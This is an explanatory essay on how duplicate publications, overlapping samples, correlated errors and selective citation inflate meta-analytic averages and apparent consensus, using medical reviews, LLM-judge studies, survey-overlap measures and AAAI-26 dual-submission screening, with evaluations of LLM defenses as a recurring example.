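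Even for ondansetron, the size of the exaggeration depends on the measure. An NNT of 6.4 means that the drug spares about 16 of every 100 patients from vomiting, and an NNT of 4.9 means about 20. By that measure, the duplicates inflated the benefit by 31%. Tramèr and colleagues also reported the share of patients free of vomiting on the drug divided by the share on the placebo. The duplicates raised this ratio from 1.36 to 1.44, or by 6%.

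The repeated trials also differ less from the rest when compared by the ratio, which was 1.44 in their originals and 1.33 in the trials published once, with overlapping confidence intervals. An NNT depends partly on how many patients would have vomited without the drug, so some of the gap between the NNTs of 3.9 and 9.5 may reflect differences between the patients rather than a larger effect of the drug.

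Reviewers therefore have no standard discount to apply to other evidence, in medicine or on LLM defenses. A reviewer who suspects duplicates has to identify them and compare their results with the rest. If the repeated results are unusually good, as with ondansetron, the average will be too high. Typical results may leave the average about right, but counting them more than once still overstates the number of studies behind it.

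## Why does counting one result several times mislead?

Duplicates can shift an average and can make it look more precise than it is. These errors have different causes, so a set of papers can have one without the other.

### How copies shift the average

In a hypothetical example, ten teams evaluate the same defense. Eight find that it cuts attack success by 30 percentage points and two find that it cuts it by 90, so the mean is 42. If the two teams with the strong result each publish it three times, a reader will find 14 reports, six of which show a 90-point cut. The mean of those reports is 55.7, although nobody has run another test.

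The size of the shift depends on which results appear more than once. If all ten teams publish three times, two thirds of the reports are duplicates, but the mean stays at 42. If only the eight teams with the weaker result publish three times, the mean falls to 34.6.

A short formula covers all these cases. Let yᵢ be the result of study i and cᵢ the number of reports about it. A reader who gives every report equal weight calculates Σcᵢyᵢ / Σcᵢ, which differs from the mean of the studies by

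bias = Cov(c, y) / c̄

Here c̄ is the average number of reports per study, and Cov(c, y) is the covariance of report counts and results, the average of the products cᵢyᵢ minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when studies with strong results have more reports, negative when they have fewer, and zero when there is no such relationship. In the example with 14 reports, c̄ is 1.4 and the average of the products is 78. The covariance is 78 − 1.4 × 42 = 19.2, and dividing it by 1.4 gives 13.7, the gap between 42 and 55.7.

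The formula explains why duplicates could make ondansetron look more effective but barely affect the averages for antidepressants. In a meta-analysis that weights studies by precision, a copy of a large study shifts the average more than a copy of a small one.

### How copies exaggerate precision

Duplicate reports make an average look more precise than it is, even when the average is right. Suppose each of the ten evaluations has a standard error of 20 points. If the results are independent, their mean has a standard error of 20/√10, or 6.3 points, and a 95% confidence interval from about 30 to 54. If every team publishes its result three times, a reader who treats the 30 reports as independent will calculate a standard error of 20/√30, or 3.7 points, and an interval from about 35 to 49. The apparent standard error shrinks by a factor of √3, or 1.73, although the extra reports contain no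 new data.

This also makes false positives more common. If the defense had no effect, a correct test at the usual 5% level would wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. With a standard error too small by a factor of 1.73, that rate rises to about 26%.

Papers can also overlap only in part, for instance by sharing some data or a baseline. Statisticians describe this with a correlation r between the papers' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For n equally precise results, each with variance σ², the variance of the mean is

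σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The σ²/n is the variance that independent results would have, and the rest comes from the errors that pairs of results share. The effective number of studies is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For twelve papers with r = 0.5, this is 12/6.5, or about 1.8. A correlation of 0.5 is quite possible. If twelve teams compared their defenses with the same test of the undefended model, and that test was as noisy as each team's test of its own defense, their results would have a correlation of exactly 0.5.

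| Correlation r | Effective number, 12 papers | Effective number, 100 papers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The upper limit is 1/r, no matter how many papers appear. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the problem more generally in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called such upper bounds "remarkably low".

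The formula also works for plain copies. If ten studies are each reported three times, each of the 30 reports has a correlation of 1 with two others and 0 with the remaining 27. The average correlation is 2/29, which gives an effective number of exactly ten.

### Measured correlations

Nobody seems to have estimated r for papers on LLM defenses. Researchers have estimated it for language models that act as judges, which grade answers or choose the better of two. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can see which judges make the same mistakes.

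*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Groups of five were worth about 2.0 on average. The formula for these estimates, which Kohli credits to a 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish, gives a limit of about 2.6, however many similar judges are added.

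Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 in a panel of ten judges, made up of five small models with two prompts each. The ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Better models didn't solve the problem. Three leading models from different companies were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 judges.

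The team also showed how such correlations can change a conclusion. In one example, ten judges voted on 100 pairs of answers. A test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference between two sets of answers, but a test that treated each pair as one observation did not. The team repeated this with thousands of random samples. In 28% of samples for one type of question, only the test on individual votes found a significant difference. For two other types, this happened in at most 2% of samples, so ignoring the correlation does not always change the conclusion.

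The effective number is a rough summary because it assumes that all pairs have about the same correlation. Kohli checked it with a second method that doesn't need this assumption and got almost the same answer. Hossain and colleagues warn that if errors become concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

### How double counting gets into a meta-analysis

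Reviewers can count data twice without including a duplicate paper. Senn describes a meta-analysis that included the same trial twice, once directly and once through an earlier pooled analysis, and gives several other examples.

One meta-analysis compared short and long courses of antibiotics for ear infections. It included a trial with two long-course groups, of 178 and 189 patients, and one short-course group of 197. The reviewers entered this trial as two comparisons, with 375 and 386 patients, which counted the short-course group twice and raised the total from 564 patients to 761. They seem to have done the same with at least two other trials. Any chance error in the short-course group also affects both comparisons, so their results have a correlation of about 0.5 if outcomes vary equally in all three groups.

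In another case, reviewers included both a trial's preliminary report on short-term results and its final report, which contained the same short-term data. Senn also criticizes an analysis of animal experiments that treated rat pups from one litter as independent. The pups share a mother, so ten pups from one litter provide less evidence than ten from separate litters.

Quality checklists did little to prevent such mistakes. Senn examined a popular one with ten questions. Six concerned how reviewers had searched for and selected studies, and none directly addressed double counting. He argued that finding nonexistent evidence is at least as serious as missing real evidence, and that readers should be able to check a meta-analysis rather than have to trust its authors. More than two years after he reported the error in the antibiotics review to the Cochrane Collaboration, which had also published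 the review, there was still no correction.

### Keeping one report per study

The simplest remedy is to keep only one report from each study. This corrects the average and the precision, but the reviewer has to know which reports come from the same study and needs a rule for choosing one.

*Double-counting of populations in evidence synthesis in public health* (Hussein, Nevill and colleagues, 2022) describes a review of COVID-19 and ethnicity that used this remedy. Four of the eligible studies drew on UK Biobank, a large database of volunteers. The reviewers preferred peer-reviewed papers to preprints, and then larger studies to smaller ones, which left one of the four. Removing overlapping studies lowered the estimated risk of infection for Asian people from 1.63 to 1.50 times that of white people and widened the confidence interval from 1.39–1.92 to 1.24–1.83. A similar correction to the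 results on deaths made little difference.

Leaving out the smaller of two overlapping studies can lose data, because it may include people whom the larger one does not. Preferring peer-reviewed papers can also introduce publication bias. Hussein and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to calculate the result with and without the doubtful studies.

Sometimes all the results come from one data set. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies*, developed a method for projects in which many teams analyze the same data, or one team analyzes them in many ways. If K teams take part, each result gets a weight of 1/K, so that the data count only once in total. For results with the same standard error se, the standard error of the average is

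√(se² + τ²/K)

where τ measures how much the results vary because of the analysts' choices. More analyses reduce the uncertainty about those choices, but the standard error never falls below se, because the data stay the same.

One of their examples asks whether people who have never married have more heart attacks and strokes than people who live with a partner. Researchers had estimated the difference from one European survey, using the sets of control variables that 16 teams had chosen. Under a standard meta-analysis, the data appear about 120,000 times more probable if there is a difference than if there is none. With the correction, they appear about seven times more probable if there is no difference. The estimated difference is about 12% in both analyses, so the reversal comes entirely from counting the data more than once.

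### Adjusting for partial overlap

When papers share only some of their data, a reviewer may prefer to keep them all and adjust the calculation, for example with cluster-robust standard errors. The reviewer sorts the results into groups, such as all results from one study, and estimates the uncertainty from how the groups vary. This method requires groups that don't overlap. It makes the confidence interval more accurate but doesn't change the average, so the mean in the invented example would still be 55.7.

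A multilevel model can also adjust the average. It estimates how much results vary within and between studies, then gives less weight to each result from a study that supplies many. In the example, this would move the mean back toward 42. The method works best when groups are nested, such as reports within studies and studies within countries.

Overlapping studies can't always be sorted into separate groups. Bom and Rachinger (2024), in *Accounting for sample overlap in economics meta-analyses*, describe reviews in which several studies use data from the same country, some of them combining it with data from other countries. Grouping by study misses the overlap between studies, and grouping by country fails because some studies use data from several. Papers on LLM defenses could have the same problem, since a paper may share authors with a second paper and test data with a third.

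Their solution, which they first proposed in 2020, is called generalized weights. It needs the sample size and standard error of every result, and the number of observations that each pair of results shares. If samples of size N_A and N_B have C observations in common, the method estimates the correlation between their errors as

r = C / √(N_A × N_B)

For example, one study used 25 years of US data and another used 19 of those years. The estimated correlation between their results is 19/√(25 × 19), or 0.87. The reviewer calculates this for every pair of results, then gives more weight to results with more data of their own. If three results are equally precise and two of them have a correlation of 0.5, those two each get a weight of 2/7 and the third gets 3/7.

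Bom and Rachinger tested generalized weights on simulated meta-analyses in which the true average effect was zero, varying the number of studies, the share with overlapping samples and the amount of data those samples had in common. A standard meta-analysis should have found a false effect 5% of the time. With 512 studies, half of them overlapping heavily, it did so in up to 55% of simulations. Generalized weights reduced this to about 6%. With 32 studies, the standard method's highest rate was about 13%. The rate rises with the number of studies because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking as studies are added, while the error from the shared data remains.

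In these simulations, overlap made the average less accurate because the shared data had too much influence. It did not bias the average, because which samples overlapped was unrelated to their results. In large meta-analyses with considerable overlap, generalized weights cut the mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, by a factor of two to five.

The method had a similar effect on real data. Bom and Rachinger applied it to 578 estimates, from 68 studies, of how much public capital such as roads adds to economic output. Almost half of the estimates used US data, and most of those covered the years 1970 to 1985. The method barely changed the average, from 0.126 to 0.134, but raised its standard error from 0.008 to 0.013. The standard method had made the evidence look much more precise than it was.

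Generalized weights also have limits. The formula tends to overstate the correlation when studies analyze the shared data in different ways, which makes the confidence interval too wide. When two samples are identical, the calculation fails unless the reviewer also allows for real differences between the studies' effects, so it makes sense to remove plain copies first.

### When nobody knows the overlap

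All these remedies need information that papers often leave out. Hussein and colleagues report that in a review of leg amputations in the UK, nearly all the studies covered overlapping periods, but none gave enough detail to show how many patients they shared. The reviewers did not calculate an average.

Zhang, Friede and Mathes (2026), in *Identifying the potential of sample overlap in evidence synthesis of observational studies*, note that the number of shared patients is rarely available outside genetics. They propose comparing details that papers usually report, such as places and dates, which can rule out overlap but can't measure it. For example, two studies can't share a hospital visit if one covers only London and the other only Leeds, but they might if both cover London in 2020.

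The team tried this on the 51 studies in the COVID-19 review. At least 50 combinations of studies had identical ranges for the characteristics the team compared, so they could have included the same people. Based on those characteristics, the largest set of studies that certainly had no overlap contained only five. These five still included 14.3 million of the 17.2 million people in the original count, because a few studies were very large. Among the first ten studies, avoiding all possible overlap meant losing about 35% of the people.

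The comparison can also help reviewers find duplicates they have missed. In a review of cancer screening during the pandemic, two of 39 studies matched on place, time and disease. Zhang and colleagues read both and found that one summarized the other's findings. They had to read the papers to learn this, because matching details show only that overlap is possible.

A reviewer who cannot establish how much the papers overlap can still calculate a range for the effective number. For the twelve papers above, it is 5.7 if r is 0.1 and 1.8 if r is 0.5. The exact correlation matters little if a conclusion holds at both values, but a conclusion that holds only at 0.1 depends on the unchecked assumption that the correlation is low.

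### Errors that every study shares

Correcting for overlap accounts for chance errors that some results share, but it cannot remove a systematic error that affects every study in the same direction. Suppose all ten evaluations in the invented example omit the strongest attacks, and each therefore overstates the defense's benefit by 20 points. The true mean is 22, but the studies average 42. Removing every duplicate would leave the average at 42, and a wider confidence interval would still be centered there.

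If only some studies have an error, a reviewer can compare them with the others. Bom and Rachinger simulated a set of studies in which half omitted an important variable, which biased those studies' results. A meta-analysis that recorded which studies omitted the variable could estimate the bias and remove it. This doesn't work when every study has the same flaw, because the reviewer has no unflawed studies for comparison.

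Reweighting can do little in that situation, as the language-model judges show. On 51 of Kohli's 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. No weighting could produce the right answer on those items, because no judge had given it. Across all the data sets, established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when the methods had access to the correct answers. Kohli could detect the shared errors only because 100 people had labeled each item separately. Similarly, detecting a flaw shared by a body of studies takes a new test without that flaw.

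## How do overlapping papers and surveys create an appearance of agreement?

Few readers can test a defense themselves, so most look at whether published papers agree, and many rely on surveys to find out. Agreement is good evidence when the sources could easily have disagreed, but much weaker evidence when they share data, copy one another or summarize the same few papers.

### When agreement is evidence

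The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 how much depends on independence. His jury theorem concerns judges who vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each judge is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. For an odd number of judges n, the chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. If p is above one half, this chance rises toward certainty as n grows. Eleven judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 75% of the time, and 101 such judges do so about 98% of the time.

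Copying removes some or all of this gain:

| How the eleven judges vote | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All vote independently | 75% |
| Three share one judge's opinion, eight vote independently | 70% |
| Six share one judge's opinion, five vote independently | 60% |
| All share one judge's opinion | 60% |

If six of eleven judges always share the same opinion, they decide every case, however the other five vote. Most groups of papers fall somewhere between full independence and full copying, so the effective number of studies matters more than the number of papers.

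Unanimity can be especially misleading. Suppose eleven judges, each right 60% of the time, all choose the same one of two answers that seemed equally likely beforehand. If the judges are independent, the odds are about 86 to 1 that they are right. If ten of them copied the eleventh, the odds are only 3 to 2. Independent judges this reliable would all agree less than 0.4% of the time, so perfect agreement among moderately reliable sources is a reason to suspect copying, unless the question was easier than it looked.

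Independence doesn't help if the judges are usually wrong. When each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the available evidence is misleading, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time.

### How citations turned a few experiments into a consensus

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced how one medical claim gained acceptance through citation. The claim was that muscle fibers in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce and are injured by β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 journal articles had presented this as likely or established.

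Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed β amyloid or two related molecules in this disease. He recorded what each paper stated about the claim and which papers it cited in support, 675 citations in all. He then used an algorithm similar to those behind search engines to find the most authoritative papers in this network.

Only four of the top ten papers contained experimental data on whether the molecules were present in patients' muscle. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. The evidence underlying the consensus therefore probably included a covert duplicate.

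Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients and found no affected fibers in 28 of them and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibers. But the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had also written two of the contrary ones, and it never cited one of them again, though it cited other data papers on the subject 104 times. Greenberg concludes that the bias was against the findings rather than the people who reported them.

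Review articles then multiplied the apparent support. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains in which each paper cites the next. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all paths. Greenberg calls this amplification, because papers with no data on the claim expanded the apparent support for it.

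The number of paths is a poor measure of how strongly anyone believed the claim. If ten papers each cite four reviews, and each review cites the same experiment, there are 40 paths to one experiment. Comparing the claim's support with the contrary findings is more informative. Review articles did not mention those findings, and the 21 critical citations in the network produced only 28 paths.

Some papers also changed the content of what they cited:

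- One team had found none of the proteins in three of five patients, and had seen them in only a few fibers in the other two. Three later papers cited this work as confirmation of the claim.
- An early paper proposed that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the flat statement that the deposits come first.
- Of 37 citations supporting that statement about timing, nine led to papers that did not discuss timing at all.
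- Seven papers cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers, 17 times in total.

These habits also appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 proposals from the US National Institutes of Health, which released nine. Eight of the nine contained biased citations or claims that the cited papers did not support.

Greenberg simulated a network in which papers that supported the claim also acknowledged the contrary findings available at the time, to see how much the bias mattered. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities in the simulation. This is good evidence that selective citation produced the one-sided consensus. It does not show that the claim is false, since Greenberg did no experiments on muscle. Nor can a study of one claim show how often this happens. Classifying citations also takes judgment, and Greenberg admits that readers could disagree about whether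 finding proteins in two of five patients confirms the claim.

The same process could affect a claim about LLM defenses. Suppose one team tests a filter on one model with a fixed list of attacks and finds that 1% succeed. A survey repeats the figure without these conditions, and twenty papers cite the survey as evidence that filters stop jailbreaks. A reader could then find 22 papers that agree, although they all rely on one test. Criticism can spread in the same way if many papers cite the same few re-tests as proof that defenses fail.

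### Selective citation without bad intent

Authors can contribute to a false consensus without meaning to mislead anyone. Greenberg suggests that the amyloid claim may have been an information cascade, in which people see an advantage in following the prevailing view regardless of their own information. Repeating an accepted claim can make a paper easier to publish and a grant easier to win.

Memory is also selective. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop recalls that in talks on children's language disorders, she used to cite three twin studies that all pointed to a strong genetic influence. A 2005 twin study found something very different. She knew its results and had worked with the researchers, but she left it out of her talks for a year or two and noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review.

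Greenberg points out that authors could avoid amplification by citing only papers with data. This would help, but it can also hide where they got their information. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes authors who learn about a paper from a second paper and then cite only the original. If five authors take the same misreading from one review and cite only the original experiment, their reference lists will make it look as if all five read the experiment and understood it the same way.

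### Measuring the overlap between surveys

Surveys can create a false appearance of agreement, even when every citation is accurate, because they may cover the same papers. Researchers in medicine face this problem when they write overviews, which combine the findings of several systematic reviews. *Weighted corrected covered area (wCCA)* (Ying, Bougioukas and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual measure of overlap and proposes a refinement.

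The usual measure is the corrected covered area (CCA):

CCA = (N − r) / (rc − r)

Here c is the number of surveys, r is the number of distinct papers they include, and N is the total number of inclusions, so a paper that appears in three surveys adds three to N. The top of the fraction is the number of repeat inclusions, and the bottom is the number of repeats there would be if every survey included every paper. The CCA is 0% if no paper appears in more than one survey and 100% if all the surveys include the same papers.

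Suppose five surveys of LLM defenses include 40 distinct papers between them, but their individual counts add up to 120. Of the 160 possible repeat inclusions, 80 occur, so the corrected covered area (CCA) is 50%. Someone who added up the five counts would overstate the number of papers threefold.

Reviewers customarily call a CCA of up to 5% slight, 6% to 10% moderate, 11% to 15% high, and anything above 15% very high. Ying and colleagues treat these thresholds as guidelines. The thresholds are low because the reviews in an overview usually address different questions within a topic. Surveys that address the same question should overlap much more, and two complete ones would have a CCA of 100%. A high value therefore doesn't count against the surveys, but it does mean that their agreement adds little evidence about the defenses. A low value may mean that each survey missed many relevant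 papers.

The CCA is also an average across surveys, so it can be low even when two of them include exactly the same papers. If ten surveys include ten papers each, and two include the same ten while the other eight have no papers in common with any other survey, the CCA is only 1.2%. Ying and colleagues therefore advise against using the overall figure alone to decide whether to include a particular review.

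Publication dates also matter, especially in a fast-moving field, because a survey cannot include a paper that came out after it. If 20 of the 40 papers in the example appeared after two of the five surveys, 40 of the possible repeats were impossible. Leaving them out of the denominator raises the CCA from 50% to 67%.

The ordinary CCA also gives every study the same weight, regardless of its size. Ying and colleagues' weighted version replaces each study's count of one with the square root of its sample size, because the precision of an estimate grows roughly with that square root. In one of their examples, a review of six trials of zinc supplements and a review of 14 trials of iron supplements shared one trial, giving a CCA of 5.3%. The shared trial had 836 participants, so the weighted CCA was 6.6%. If the trial had had 2,836 participants, the weighted CCA would have been 11.5%.

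Weighting can also lower the measured overlap. Two reviews about garlic and related vegetables shared three studies, for a CCA of 12%. One covered stomach cancer and the other cancers of the mouth, throat and nearby organs. They used the same healthy comparison groups from these studies but different cancer patients. Counting only the people who appeared in both reviews reduced the overlap to 3.8%.

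Anyone can apply the measure to surveys of LLM defenses by comparing the papers they use as evidence. A preprint and its conference version must count as one paper, or the overlap will look smaller than it is when one survey cites the preprint and another cites the conference version. Sample sizes also mean less than they do in medicine, because a team can run thousands of automated attacks on a single model. The result is precise for that model but may be a poor guide to others.

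### When another review is useful

It can be useful to have more than one review of a subject. Puljak and Lund (2023), in *Definition, harms, and prevention of redundant systematic reviews*, found no agreed definition of a redundant review. They quote David Moher, a research methods specialist, who suggested in 2013 that most people would accept two or three similar reviews of a topic but find four or more too many.

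Puljak and Lund consider it justified to repeat a review if the earlier one used inadequate methods, and to update one if new studies could change the result. Repeating a review can also catch mistakes, such as the double-counted trials that Senn found in published meta-analyses. When a second team checks the same studies and reaches the same conclusion, readers have more reason to trust the first team's selection and calculations, but they have no additional evidence from patients.

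Many repeats seem to lack such a purpose. Puljak and Lund describe a study, then unpublished, of 1,054 planned COVID-19 reviews in PROSPERO, a public registry. For 13% of them, the registry already held at least one very similar plan when they were submitted. Only four entries included a reason for the repetition, although PROSPERO advised authors to explain it. Some teams may not have known about the earlier plans, because the registry had sometimes taken up to six months to publish new entries.

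Overlapping reviews can also create an appearance of disagreement. Puljak and Lund note that different teams have reviewed the same topic and reached conflicting results, which lets readers pick the review that suits them. If the reviews cover the same studies, the conflict comes from the reviewers' choices rather than from a conflict between experiments.

Repetition can be wasteful without creating false agreement. *Meta-research evaluating redundancy and use of systematic reviews when planning new studies* (Lund, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1992 analysis of trials of a heart attack treatment. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that the treatment reduced deaths. Researchers then ran 25 more trials with 34,542 patients, which hardly changed the estimated benefit but narrowed its confidence interval. Those trials may have been unnecessary, but the added precision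 was real because they had new patients, whereas 25 more reviews of the first eight trials would have added no precision.

Lund and colleagues also checked whether their own sources were independent. They gathered 69 studies that looked for redundant health research or asked whether researchers took account of earlier work. The studies came from 41 separate groups of authors, and all but two reported a problem. That is far better support than the amyloid claim's four data papers from one laboratory. But Lund and colleagues could not rule out publication bias, which could affect all 41 groups alike. Only four of the 69 studies examined redundancy among systematic reviews, so there is little evidence on that point.

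### Machine-written surveys

Language models have made surveys much easier to write. On October 31, 2025, arXiv, a preprint server that many AI researchers use, announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that it now considers computer science review articles (including surveys) and position papers, which argue for an opinion, only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. According to the news site 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and complained that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

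The announcement gave no figures on machine-written reviews, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimated them by running two detection methods on the titles and abstracts of computer science papers. For 2025, one method classed 43% of reviews and 23% of other papers as machine-written, and the other classed 28% and 19%. Reviews are much less common than other papers, though, so the estimated number of machine-written reviews that year was about 4,800, compared with 26,800 other machine-written papers. Elazar and Antoniak argue that restricting only reviews therefore does little to reduce moderators' work.

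Elazar and Antoniak found that, among the ten most common subfields of computer science, reviews in cryptography and security had the highest estimated share of machine-written text, at 31% by one method and 25% by the other. They have no explanation for this. Their detectors can't distinguish a survey that a model wrote from one that a researcher wrote and a model polished. When they ran one detector on the full texts of papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58%.

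These figures concern who wrote the surveys, not how much they overlap. A person can write a survey that repeats an earlier one, and a model might find papers that earlier surveys missed. Peer review may remove some weak surveys, but arXiv's rule does not require a survey to cover new papers or disclose how much it shares with others.

A year later, arXiv limited submissions of every kind to two papers a month for each submitter (telescoper, 2026). The blogger telescoper expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and attributes part of the growth to AI tools. In October, the first month of the limit, arXiv received about 42,000 new papers, according to Times Higher Education's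 *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

Machine-written surveys might also agree because the models behind them share errors, which the corrected covered area would not detect. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues studied panels of language-model judges and found that different models often made the same mistakes. If several survey writers ask similar models to summarize a defense paper, the same misreading could appear in all their surveys. Even a careful reader who compares the surveys might take their agreement as a sign that the summary is correct. The surest way to catch such an error is to read the original paper.

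## How common are overlapping papers in AI research?

Nobody has measured how many published AI papers repeat one another. The best available count covers submissions to a single conference, AAAI-26. In July 2026, Wagstaff and colleagues, who helped organize the conference, reported that it had rejected 141 of its 22,423 main-track submissions because they overlapped with other submissions. They believe they missed many more.

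The organizers were looking for dual submission, in which authors send identical or very similar papers to one or more conferences at the same time without disclosing it. If reviewers accept both papers, readers find two reports of one study.

### Four kinds of overlap

Wagstaff and colleagues distinguish four kinds of overlapping papers:

- Exact duplicates are copies of the same paper.
- Obfuscated duplicates describe the same contribution in different words, which makes them hard to detect.
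- "Alternative universe" papers address the same problem with only minor variations in approach, and don't mention each other.
- Salami slices divide one project into several thin papers.

Suppose a team publishes a paper on a filter against prompt injection. If they rename the filter, rewrite the text, and publish it again, the second paper is an obfuscated duplicate. If they instead replace one component of the filter with a similar one and present each version as a separate invention, they have written two alternative universe papers.

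Von Elm and colleagues sorted medical duplicates by whether the patients and outcomes were the same. The AAAI-26 categories are based on the contribution, so they don't always show whether two papers report the same results. An alternative universe paper may add some evidence through new experiments, while an obfuscated duplicate may add none. Some of the obfuscated pairs at AAAI-26 had results that matched to the last decimal place.

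### How the organizers screened the papers

At first, the organizers compared AAAI-26 submissions only with those at nine other conferences that were reviewing papers at about the same time. Then they noticed that two of the NeurIPS papers under suspicion each closely resembled two different AAAI-26 submissions, so they also compared AAAI-26 submissions with one another.

In the first step, software scored the similarity of titles and abstracts by representing the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and comparing the lists. For most of the other conferences, the organizers kept every pair with a score of at least 0.9. Within AAAI-26, they kept every pair with a shared author, whatever its score, and added about as many pairs with no shared author but very similar abstracts.

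In the second step, OpenAI's GPT-5 read both papers in full and rated their overlap from 0 to 5. A 4 meant extensive overlap that the authors should have reported, and a 5 meant clear plagiarism, with text, methods or results reused word for word. The prompt asked whether the papers were "malicious attempts" to get around the rules, which may have made high ratings more likely. The ratings were fairly stable when the organizers ran 37 pairs 16 times each. Most pairs kept the same rating, and some moved between neighboring ones.

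In the third step, three organizers had to review each of the worst pairs, except exact duplicates. They used the model's ratings only to decide which pairs to read first.

| Pairs compared | Read by the model | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Pairs rated 5 that people reviewed and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-26 paper and a paper at another conference | 4,412 | 192 | 49 | 39 of 49 |
| Two AAAI-26 papers with a shared author | 16,770 | 257 | 41 | 12 of 21 |
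| Two AAAI-26 papers with no shared author | 18,250 | 37 | 4 | 3 of 3 |

A shared author was a much better warning sign than a similar abstract. The model gave a 4 or 5 to 1.8% of the AAAI-26 pairs with a shared author but only 0.2% of the pairs without one, even though the organizers had picked the latter for their similar abstracts. Separate teams often work on the same problem and describe it in similar terms. Still, people reviewed three of the pairs without a shared author and rejected all three, so a search by author name would miss some duplicates, as it did in medicine.

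### Why the true number is uncertain

Of the 141 rejected papers, which made up 0.6% of all submissions, 105 overlapped with submissions to other conferences and 36 with other AAAI-26 submissions. The model flagged 298 suspicious pairs with a shared author, covering 545 papers, or 2.4% of all submissions.

The 2.4% includes false alarms. Ordinary peer review had already eliminated 20 of the 41 pairs rated 5, so people reviewed only the other 21, and 12 of those led to rejection (57%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 78%). Most of the 298 pairs were rated 4, and a larger share of those are presumably false alarms. The 2.4% also counts both papers in each pair, whereas a reader removing duplicates would discard only one.

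The true share could also be higher than 2.4%. Wagstaff and colleagues suspect that the model missed many cases, since people rejected some pairs that it had rated only 2. The model also read only 100 of the 5,721 most similar pairs involving a NeurIPS paper, and gave 45 of them a 4 or 5. It read 21 of 1,228 such pairs for EMNLP. WACV, a computer vision conference, declined to take part in this step. The 6,828 unread pairs had less similar abstracts, so the rate among them was probably much lower, but even a 2% rate would add about 137 suspicious pairs. The comparison also could not find overlap with papers that authors had submitted elsewhere months earlier or later.

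The organizers think the true number of dual submissions is in the thousands, but this is an informed guess. They chose which papers to read by how suspicious they looked, and a reliable estimate would require a random sample. If 2,000 AAAI-26 papers were involved, that would be 9% of the total.

Not all of these authors were trying to cheat. Several were confused or surprised to learn they had broken the rules, and some assumed they could keep one paper if they withdrew the other.

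### From submissions to published papers

Overlap among submissions is weak evidence of overlap among published papers. Of the 545 suspicious papers, 318 had been withdrawn or rejected by mid-September 2025, most of them before anyone warned their authors about the overlap.

Suppose a conference accepts 20% of papers, and a team submits two versions of one project. If the decisions are independent, there is a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) that at least one version gets in and a 4% chance that both do. Dual submission can therefore tempt authors while leaving few duplicates in the proceedings. In practice, both versions would get in more often than that, because a good idea improves the chances of each. A rejected version can also remain online as a preprint or appear at a later conference, and a survey may include it.

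The AAAI-26 figures cover all of AI without a breakdown by topic, so they are not direct evidence about papers on LLM defenses. They show that some AI researchers submit overlapping papers and that conferences need considerable effort to find them. In medicine, researchers found the highest rates of duplication when they tried to collect every trial of one treatment, and nobody has reported a comparable search in AI.

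### When a model repeats someone else's idea

Researchers who use AI to generate ideas may repeat earlier work without knowing it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models. In earlier studies, experts had judged how novel such documents seemed. Gupta and Pruthi instead told their experts to assume plagiarism and search for the source, then checked the experts' findings with the researchers who wrote the original papers.

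A confirmed 24% of the documents either matched an earlier method step by step or borrowed heavily from existing work. The share rises to 36% if cases that the original authors had not verified are included. None of these documents credited the source. Automated plagiarism detectors performed poorly, mainly because they failed to find the right source paper for comparison.

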